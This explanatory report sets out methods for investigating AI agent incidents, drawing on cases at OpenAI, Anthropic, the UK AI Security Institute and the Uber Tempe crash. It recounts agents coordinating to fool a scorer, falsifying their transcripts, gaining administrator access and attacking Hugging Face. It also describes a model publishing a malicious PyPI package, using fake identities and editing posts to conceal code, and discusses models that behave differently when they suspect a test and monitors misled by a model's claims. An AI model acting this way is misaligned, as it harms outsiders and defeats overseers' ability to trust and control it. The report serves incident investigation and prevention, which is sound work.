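Developers may also keep transcripts for only a short time. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. A customer who noticed damage after five weeks might therefore find that the transcripts were gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period, extend it if an investigation begins, and set a longer one for agents that do riskier work, such as making financial decisions. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk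 systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months once its rules on those systems apply.

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that combines such an agreement with automated monitoring for misuse. This protects privacy but may leave investigators without a transcript, so customers who choose a service like this should keep their own logs.

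After an accident, a company can usually limit what it preserves to records from the systems, dates and accounts that might be involved, and widen the scope if the evidence points to others. Keeping everything forever would be a poor solution, because it would also retain the data of people who had nothing to do with the accident. In May 2025, a court in the New York Times copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The order applied for more than four months and covered a vast number of people with no connection to the dispute.

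### Repairs that destroy evidence

Many ordinary repairs erase the records an investigator needs. Reimaging a computer overwrites its disk with a clean copy of the operating system, and shutting down a container (a temporary, isolated workspace for a program) discards anything that existed only in its memory.

OpenAI's responders acted in the right order after the crash of 4 July 2026. The next day, they took the shared service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, according to OpenAI's technical report. But preserved evidence is useful only if someone studies it, and the company's incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

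The repairs that began on 20 July were much larger. OpenAI reimaged the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and started rebuilding the whole cluster, a database and the storage systems. It had good reason to hurry, since agents had obtained administrator rights over much of this equipment. In such cases, responders can disconnect a machine and copy its disk and memory before wiping it. They should write down anything they had no time to copy, so that investigators do not mistake a gap in the evidence for a period without activity.

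That day, OpenAI also saved the files its agents had stored on another company's platform instead of simply deleting them. This led it to find the Hugging Face credentials that helped connect the two companies' investigations.

However, leaving evidence in place can be dangerous. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access. Investigators should copy such material to isolated storage and then remove the original.

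The same applies to the model itself. OpenAI had locked away the research model's weights by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. A developer that keeps an up-to-date list of its models' saved versions can contain them faster and knows which ones to preserve.

### How METR tested the OpenAI records

METR could check whether its records were complete because it had a copy of the agents' message board and transcripts from individual agents, which came from different sources. Every message on the board had an author, so if no transcript contained that author's work, a transcript was missing or incomplete.

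On its second visit, METR tested whether the first set of about 285 transcripts was complete. OpenAI had put the set together to show the attack on Hugging Face, choosing transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to transcripts in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

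The test seems to have changed OpenAI's mind about what data to provide. On 3 August METR had offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader data and publishing with a clear warning about the gaps. OpenAI chose the warning because collecting the data would have taken much longer. On 12 August it sent METR the 30% figure and invited the researchers back to study a fuller dataset.

OpenAI selected this second set by a much simpler rule, including every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. This gave 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can judge a rule like this more easily, and it does not depend on anyone's early theory of what the attack looked like.

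METR then sampled another 100 messages from the board. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, found the likely author but not the action for six more, and could not trace the last one. In most of the six cases, the transcript ended too early or a container had reset and lost part of the record. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

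The wider set of transcripts changed METR's account considerably. After its second visit, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With nearly all the transcripts, it could trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that acted on it, and so reconstruct large joint projects to fool the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face had grown out of one of these projects. METR also discovered that "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, was part of an agent's name and not a stage in a plan, as it had thought. The word usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

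### The rule of three

If an investigator checks 100 random messages and can trace every one to a transcript, some transcripts could still be missing, but probably not many. If 3% of all the messages were untraceable, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

Let *p* be the share of all messages that the investigator could not trace. The chance that one random message is traceable is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all 100 are traceable is (1 − *p*)^100. If *p* were 10%, this would happen only about three times in 100,000, so a loss that large is very hard to believe. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore where

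(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 100 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So 100*p* ≈ 3, and *p* is about 3% (2.95% without the approximation). With *n* items instead of 100, the limit is about 3/*n*, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. An investigator who wants to show that less than 1% is missing must check about 300 items and find every one.

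METR could not use the rule directly because it failed to trace one message. For one failure in 100, an exact calculation puts the upper limit on the missing share at about 4.7%. The sample alone therefore supports "over 95%", though "well over 95%" is a little generous. METR failed to trace the exact actions in seven cases, so the missing share there could be as high as about 13%. Its estimate of a bit over 90% is reasonable but less certain than it sounds. A separate method suggested that container resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity.

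The calculation assumes that the investigator draws the items at random from the whole list. A hundred consecutive messages would be a bad sample, since a few agents might have written most of them. The calculation also assumes that the tracing is accurate. METR had an AI agent do the tracing, and a false match would have made the records look more complete than they were.

The main limitation is that METR sampled only messages on the main board, so the test could not detect messages that agents had deleted or sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the shared service. Some agents also exchanged files outside the service, though METR's scans suggested that these exchanges were a small minority of the traffic.

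A small missing share of the records may still include something important. Three per cent of 70,000 messages is 2,100, and the single order or warning an investigator is looking for could be among them.

### Searching for accidents that nobody has noticed

A company that has had one accident needs to know whether there were others. Anthropic began looking for incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack and found its first three within another day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

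That search was fast but incomplete. It relied on AI agents to pick the relevant material out of about 141,000 transcripts, and they missed the set that contained the fourth incident. As a result, the company undercounted the incidents. It also underestimated how long they had been going on, because the fourth incident dated from January and the other three from April or later.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then ran a far wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude read these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

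No team of people could read 481 million transcripts, so the search needed a filter. But a two-stage search finds an incident only if both stages catch it. If the first stage caught 95% of incidents and the second caught 90% of those, the search would miss about one in seven. Errors in the first stage are harder to discover because nobody reads the rejected transcripts. The search could also miss an incident if the agent caused harm without leaving the expected sign, for example by damaging an internal system without using the internet, or if the relevant part of the transcript was missing.

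Finding the four known incidents again is only slightly reassuring. A search that caught half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so the search may have been better at finding them than at finding unfamiliar incidents.

Random sampling is not much help with such rare events. If Anthropic read 3,000 of the rejected transcripts and found nothing, the rule of three would put the share of overlooked incidents below 0.1%, which could still mean more than 470,000 of them. A better test would be to plant altered copies of known incidents among the transcripts, without telling whoever runs the search, and count how many the full search finds. The copies should vary widely, and some should lack the signs that the first stage looks for.

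A company can search only the records it has. Outside testers and customers may hold their own transcripts, and the UK's AI Security Institute separately reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. A company announcing search results should therefore list the sources it did not search as well as the number of transcripts it scanned.

### Using AI to read the evidence

METR and Anthropic relied on AI to read most of their evidence. METR's AI agents made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking data for a chart, and others that were harder to notice.

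The wording of a question could greatly change the answer. When METR asked which agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, its AI classifier flagged at least 20%. Earlier versions with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer, gave about 50%. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. METR discloses these differences, but a reader who saw only one of the percentages would think it more exact than it was.

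GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and labelled it as a routine diagnostic test. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and the second analyst suggested that the first may have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but an investigator who read only the summaries would have viewed the agent's actions too favourably.

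Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its monitors, an AI system that reads transcripts to look for dangerous behaviour. It tested the monitor on the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, in which Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The monitor treated this claim as true and would have missed the incident. One remedy is to have a second AI system read only the agent's actions and their results, not its reasoning, and to have people examine any case where the two readings differ.

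The conflict of interest is more serious when the model that reads the evidence took part in the accident, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. METR worried that reading about agents working together might make the model more likely to cover for them, and was not confident that it would have caught the model lying.

The obvious solution is to use a model from another developer. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send secret transcripts to a competitor's servers, but investigators could run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on an isolated machine. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models, so they would probably make more mistakes. But their mistakes are less likely to match those of the model under investigation, and comparing the two models' results would show people where to look.

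People should also read some transcripts themselves, including ones that the AI marked as uninteresting. METR's researchers read some randomly chosen passages, but their AI agents had picked out most of what they read. An investigator can require the AI to give an exact quotation and its location for every claim, which makes checking much quicker. An ordinary text search can provide simple counts without any AI judgement.

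### Records that the agents altered

A complete set of records may still contain false ones. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The cases it noticed were small and obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out more skilful falsification, which would have been harder to detect.

The copy of the message board may also have been incomplete or altered. When OpenAI made it on 20 July, agents already had administrator access that probably let them edit or delete messages. METR saw some agents try to edit or delete messages earlier, but saw none succeed. It thought major changes were unlikely, but it had no transcripts of the agents that later gained administrator access.

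Investigators often protect digital evidence with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, recalculating the hash gives a different code. A hash made on 20 July could show that nobody had changed the copy since then, but not whether the original had been changed before that. To check the earlier period, investigators need an earlier copy or a record on a system the agents could not reach.

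METR compared some of its evidence with outside records. Its transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so it estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, although the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI then retrieved the true times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were correct to within a few minutes. Hugging Face, a more independent source, reported that it had cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts showed the agents losing access at that time.

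## Working out why it happened

Reliable records show the order of events but do not explain why they happened. Thousands of conditions had to hold before OpenAI's agents could reach Hugging Face, and an investigator has to pick out the few that matter for prevention. Investigators usually test a condition by asking whether the accident would still have happened, or been as bad, if that condition had been different. Safety engineers have several methods for finding conditions to test, but most were designed for machines that break and people who make mistakes. A language model's behaviour does not fit either description well, so AI investigators also need to run experiments.

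### Timelines, five whys and fault trees

Almost every investigation starts with a timeline. Investigators list each event with its time, its source and the person or system that acted, then mark gaps and contradictions. A column for what each person knew at the time is also useful. A timeline can mislead because one event may precede another without causing it, and because the earliest entry tends to look like the origin. METR's account of the July attack, for example, starts on a date that OpenAI chose, some weeks after the trouble began.

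The "five whys", a method from Toyota's factories, is the quickest way to look for causes. A team asks why the problem occurred, then why that answer was true, and keeps asking until it reaches a cause it can fix. This takes an hour and little training, so it suits near misses. But the team follows only one line of causes at a time. PocketOS, for example, lost its data because the agent deleted the database and because the backups had gone too. The first cause leads to the model and its misreading of the task, and the second to the cloud provider. A team in a hurry will probably follow whichever it already suspected.

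A fault tree covers all the branches of an accident's causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile's launch system. The accident goes at the top and its possible causes underneath. An AND gate joins causes that were all necessary, and an OR gate joins causes that were each sufficient. For the PocketOS accident, an AND gate would join three causes: the agent issued the command, its credentials permitted it, and the same command could reach the backups. Removing any one of these would have prevented the worst of the damage.

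Engineers can also put probabilities on a fault tree. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, they fail together once in 10,000. With AI agents, that independence is doubtful because a single condition may weaken both safeguards. An impossible task, for example, may make an agent search harder for a way out of its test environment and be more willing to use one. Fault trees also work badly when every component worked as intended, which is common in software accidents.

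### Looking beyond the last mistake

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which grew out of military aviation, sorts causes into four levels, which Ezell and colleagues list as unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. An investigator starts with the act, such as a pilot's error, and looks for evidence at each higher level. Because the categories are standard, an airline can compare a hundred accidents and notice that poor supervision recurs. However, investigators may fill in a category just because the form has a box for it. The original version also stops at the organisation, so it has no category for a negligent regulator.

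Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) for accidents in which several parts worked as designed but interacted badly. It treats safety as a problem of control, and has five steps:

1. Define the system, the hazard and the limits that should have prevented the accident.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who sets limits on whom and what information comes back.
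3. For each part of that structure, from the software to the regulator, work out what it did, what it should have done, and why its action seemed right at the time.
4. Look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as commercial pressure or poor communication.
5. Recommend changes to the structure.

CAST seems the best of these methods for a serious AI accident involving several companies. But it is also the slowest, requires access to managers as well as engineers, and can produce dozens of recommendations without showing which matter most.

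### Where an investigation stops

Every cause has causes of its own, so a "root cause" is usually the point where investigators stopped looking. They often stop at a cause they can fix, which is sensible, but they also stop too early, at a cause that is someone else's responsibility. A developer can blame its supplier's faulty test environment, for example, while the supplier blames the model's unsafe behaviour. It is better to continue until every organisation that could have prevented the accident has at least one cause it can act on. The report should call these "contributing causes", because naming a single root cause may lead readers to look for only one remedy.

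Hindsight makes the choice harder. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how an obscure nineteenth-century war had ended. They rated that ending as more predictable than people who had not heard it did, and could not set the knowledge aside when he asked them to. Hindsight also affects judgements of competence. In 1991, Robert Caplan and two colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in a set of cases, varying only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the injury was described as permanent instead of temporary, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points.

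OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, look careless now that the outcome is known. To judge them fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they had seen that month and how many of those were harmless. The investigator could also mix the alert with ordinary ones, show them all to engineers who don't know the outcome, and count how many would have stopped the evaluation. If most would have let it run, the remedy is a better alert, and disciplining the staff would achieve little.

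### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 40 mph killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was streaming a television show on her phone. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

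The operator's inattention seemed enough to explain the crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was looking down at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact, and her final long glance began about six seconds before it. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

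The car's own data added a second account:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between unknown object and vehicle | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
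| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors worked, but each time the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the history of that object's movement. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object, and it assigned no direction of travel to unknown objects. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it made no provision for jaywalkers.

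Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the car travelled about 60 feet while the software checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act, without alerting her. If the software then calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision, it would not brake hard to make the collision less severe.

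Removing the braking delay alone would have achieved little. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking immediately, within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The lost tracking history mattered much more. The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact. If the software had detected by then that she was walking into its path, the car could have stopped in roughly 140 feet within the same limits.

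The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies thought the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but even considerably worse performance might have saved her life.

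Management decisions had left one distracted person as the main protection. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and that the unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. People tend to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works, an effect known as automation complacency. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. The board attributed these weaknesses to an inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

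The HFACS categories cover much of this, from the operator's glances to the missing safety plan, but none naturally fits software that doesn't keep a pedestrian's previous positions. CAST therefore suits the accident better.

An investigation that stopped at "operator error" would have led Uber to dismiss the operator and remind the others to watch the road. It would have missed the fixes involving the software, the Volvo brakes, the second operator and attention checks, as well as the need for a safety management system. The board sent six recommendations to the federal road-safety regulator, Arizona, an association of motor-vehicle administrators and Uber, and none was about this operator. The board was right that she should have been watching, but it is a pity that it put her first in its short statement of probable cause, since many people read nothing else.

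### Experiments on the model

Investigators of the Tempe crash could trace the car's loss of Herzberg's tracking history to a design rule. With a language model, investigators have to make changes and see whether the model behaves differently.

Investigators first try to reproduce the behaviour. They run the same version of the model many times under the same conditions and count how often the behaviour occurs, using a definition they wrote beforehand. After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

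These results make it hard to dismiss the original incident as a freak event, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use because an AI auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Failing to reproduce an incident can also mislead. None of Anthropic's production models attacked Hugging Face in a simplified re-creation of the July incident, but this shows little about OpenAI's research model, which was trained differently and ran alongside far more AI agents.

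Rerunning the model with one factor changed gives better evidence about causes. Investigators often do this by cutting off a real transcript just before the harmful action, editing one detail and letting the model continue. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the decision unchanged, the model went on to use the company's site in about 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record showing that the company was a long-established business left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining use was harmless reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's mistake was therefore mainly about permission, and telling it more clearly that the company was real would have done little to prevent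 it.

When investigators rerun a model from a transcript, the model continues from a record already full of its own bad decisions, which weakens the method. Claude Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rerun that starts late in a transcript may therefore measure the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing more than the original cause.

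#### An invented example

Suppose that a coding agent has deleted files outside its assigned folder, and investigators notice that one of the tests its code had to pass was impossible. They run the agent 50 times under the original conditions, and it deletes outside files in 18 runs. They repair the test and run it another 50 times. Now it deletes outside files in 3 runs. (All these numbers are invented.)

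The rates are 36% and 6%, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the impossible test made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide only about four times in 10,000 (Fisher's exact test). The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 45 percentage points.

The impossible test almost certainly makes the deletions more common in this setup. It is not the only cause, because 32 runs with the impossible test went well and 3 runs with the repaired test did not. Something else, presumably in the model's training, makes it respond to an impossible test by deleting files. The experiment does not show how the model learned to do this.

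The result also does not prove that the impossible test caused the original accident. Repairing the test lowered the rate of bad runs from 36% to 6%. If the repair never makes a run worse, about five in six of the bad runs would have gone well with a working test. A working test would then probably have prevented the original accident too, as long as the experiment closely resembled it.

Investigators should also check that they changed only one thing. Repairing the test may let the agent finish sooner, leaving it less time to delete anything, and in that case a time limit might work as well as the repair. Investigators should report every other change they tried, because the largest effect among many comparisons may be partly due to chance. A 6% deletion rate is still unsafe, because a company that ran the repaired version a thousand times a day would have about 60 such deletions.

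### Tracing a habit to its training

To learn where a tendency came from, investigators can search the training records for similar behaviour and check whether training rewarded it. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or computer was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks that could not be solved. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, which suggests that training did not consistently reward it.

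Searching a model's training material can identify possible causes, but little more. There is so much material that investigators can find an example of almost any behaviour if they look long enough. A model can also pick up a behaviour from training on something that looks quite different. In the Hugging Face re-creation, the only model to carry out the attack was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

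The most direct way to test a suspected cause in the training data is to retrain the model, as in the ablation tests METR proposed. Researchers train two copies of the model from the same point, leaving the suspect material out of one. They can also add material they think was missing. Anthropic had made two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without these exercises because employees found it more usable, and now calls that choice a mistake.

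Those two versions are hard to compare because training for the released one also added penalties for asking unnecessary questions, which might well discourage a model from checking whether a target is in scope. Anthropic later ran a cleaner experiment, taking a checkpoint from midway through training and training it with a wider range of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. An AI grader scored only 60 runs of each model, all in simulated scenarios, so the exact gap is uncertain. Training runs are also expensive, and outsiders can't do them without the company's help.

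Examining a model's internals can show whether its written reasoning is complete. One of Anthropic's tools translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. At 234 points in the Mythos 5 transcript, the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, but at 44 of those points the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. This might mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. However, the tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up content. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence, which seems right, and an investigator should never base an accusation of dishonesty on it.

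Asking the model takes less work, but the answer depends heavily on the question. In 75% of samples, Opus 4.7 initially answered that it had permission to attack the company. When investigators then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had none. A human witness might do the same under pressure, and the concession wouldn't show what either of them thought at the time.

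### The four Claude incidents

All four incidents occurred in "capture-the-flag" exercises built by the same outside company. In these exercises, an AI model breaks into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available, and the instructions didn't list the permitted targets.

Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of factor in such cases. System factors are choices in a model's training and design, contextual factors are the conditions and information it meets during the task, and cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The cognitive error comes last in the chain, and the other factors help to produce it. Their framework would sort the four incidents like this:

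| Model | Harm | Context | System | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database | Found credentials that gave it real internet access | Released without some training on accepting limits | Explained away signs that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system | Its target shut down after 24 hours, and it had no way to give up | No confirmed cause | Tested whether the internet was real and got the wrong answer |
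| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user records and deleted an account | The company's name nearly matched the fictional one | No confirmed cause | Recognised a real company but assumed it had permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read personal information | A faulty command stopped it from quitting | No confirmed cause | Assumed that the machines it found belonged to the exercise |

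On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents it had found by then as closer to operational failures. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a failure of operational security and two problems in the models. The September assessment calls these problems biased reasoning and recklessness.

The misconfiguration was a cause, since none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. But it cannot explain why the models behaved so differently once they were online. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally broke its own target, tried to quit, and later tried seven more times. The command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software, a separate fault from the open internet connection. When Anthropic reran the Opus 4.6 version with a working way to give up, it abandoned the task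 every time within four turns of losing its target. The research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

Claude Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. It had read that an employee of its fictional target would install a certain software package, and it found that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It spent most of the session getting an account there, including looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and then published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter that company's database.

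The model wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about PyPI's defences against bots. In its next step, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly said this about only 1%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's bias towards believing it was in a simulation, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly, whereas the original was working on a task and didn't address the question for 27% of the evidence. But the original labelled the remaining 72% as part of the simulation, which is still strong evidence of bias.

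If the model sincerely mistook the real internet for a simulation, that would not fully explain its actions either. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. Only telling it outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

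The framework works well here because it separates faults that different organizations are responsible for. The outside company could fix the connection, and Anthropic could fix the quit command and the training. But the framework has no separate category for management decisions, such as preferring the more usable version of Claude Mythos 5, so an investigator should add a level from HFACS or use CAST alongside it.

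### The AI Security Institute's case

Another accident in July was close to a natural experiment on the misconfiguration, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately opened the internet connection for its own hacking exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

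In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even though nobody had left a connection open by mistake. Nobody had given it false information about internet access either, which weakens the excuse that a misleading prompt caused its behaviour at Anthropic. The model itself also seems to matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35.

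AISI's setup still contributed. Some instructions mistakenly ruled out the route to the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of its 10 runs with these instructions. But AISI also saw unauthorised actions in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the runs had no live monitoring. AISI also blames itself for continuing to allow open internet access as models became more capable, an organisational cause of the kind companies often leave out. In its later analysis, AISI (2026) treats its setup and the model's behaviour as separate problems, writing that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

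#### Why did newer models behave better?

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. XenoSpectrum reports that both found far less of this behaviour in newer models but interpreted the improvement differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being evaluated. Both could be true, but better training should also help when nobody is testing the model, whereas caution that depends on recognising a test may disappear outside it.

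AISI's worry has some basis. An AI judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. The forum writer cheema (2026) cites these Anthropic figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

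A model that believes it is being tested may behave worse or better, depending on what it takes the test to be. If it concludes that nothing around it is real, it may take harmful actions it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had stated that their surroundings were simulated. If a model concludes instead that someone is grading its conduct, it may behave better than usual. An investigator who counts both conclusions as "evaluation awareness" could find no overall effect because the two effects cancel out.

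Anthropic's retraining experiment makes it likely that training helped. However, Anthropic measured the improvement in simulated scenarios, so test awareness could have affected the scores there too. Replaying the real incident transcripts avoids part of this problem. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI attack, Mythos 5.1 declined to go on in about 85% of reruns, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.1 was judging another model's plan for a single turn, which is easier than abandoning its own.

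AISI's caution therefore seems justified for now. A better experiment would give old and new models the same task while varying how much it looked like a test. It would also record separately whether each model thought its surroundings were fake and whether it thought someone was grading it. If the newer models stayed careful even when they showed no sign of suspecting a test, Anthropic's explanation would be much more convincing.

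## Turning findings into measures that prevent a recurrence

An accident can recur even after responders find its cause. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders worked out how agents had taken over Artifactory, the shared software service, and closed that route by the next day. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the same service by a different route. Fixing the first flaw had not changed the conditions that made agents look for flaws.

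### What a corrective action needs

Investigation reports often end with promises such as "strengthen monitoring" or "improve coordination". An organisation can claim to have kept these whatever it does. A useful corrective action names the cause it addresses, one person who must carry it out, a deadline, a test of success, and someone outside the team who decides whether it is finished. The alert of 27 June, after which OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue, might have led to an action like this one (the details are invented):

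| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause | On-call staff could let an evaluation continue without knowing what its agents were doing |
| Action | Software stops any evaluation whose agents scan the internal network, and two named managers must approve a restart |
| Owner | The head of research infrastructure |
| Deadline | 30 days, with no hacking evaluations until then |
| Test | 60 surprise drills, in which the software stops the evaluation within five minutes every time |
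| Outside check | An engineer from another division runs the drills and decides whether to close the action |

The owner should be one person with the authority to make the change, because the members of a committee can each assume that someone else is doing it. The test should measure the result, because teams often call an action complete once they have installed the software or held the course, and neither shows that the action works.

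The NTSB tracks every recommendation it makes, judges the recipient's response and decides for itself when to close it. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days, but companies do not have to reply.

### Strong and weak actions

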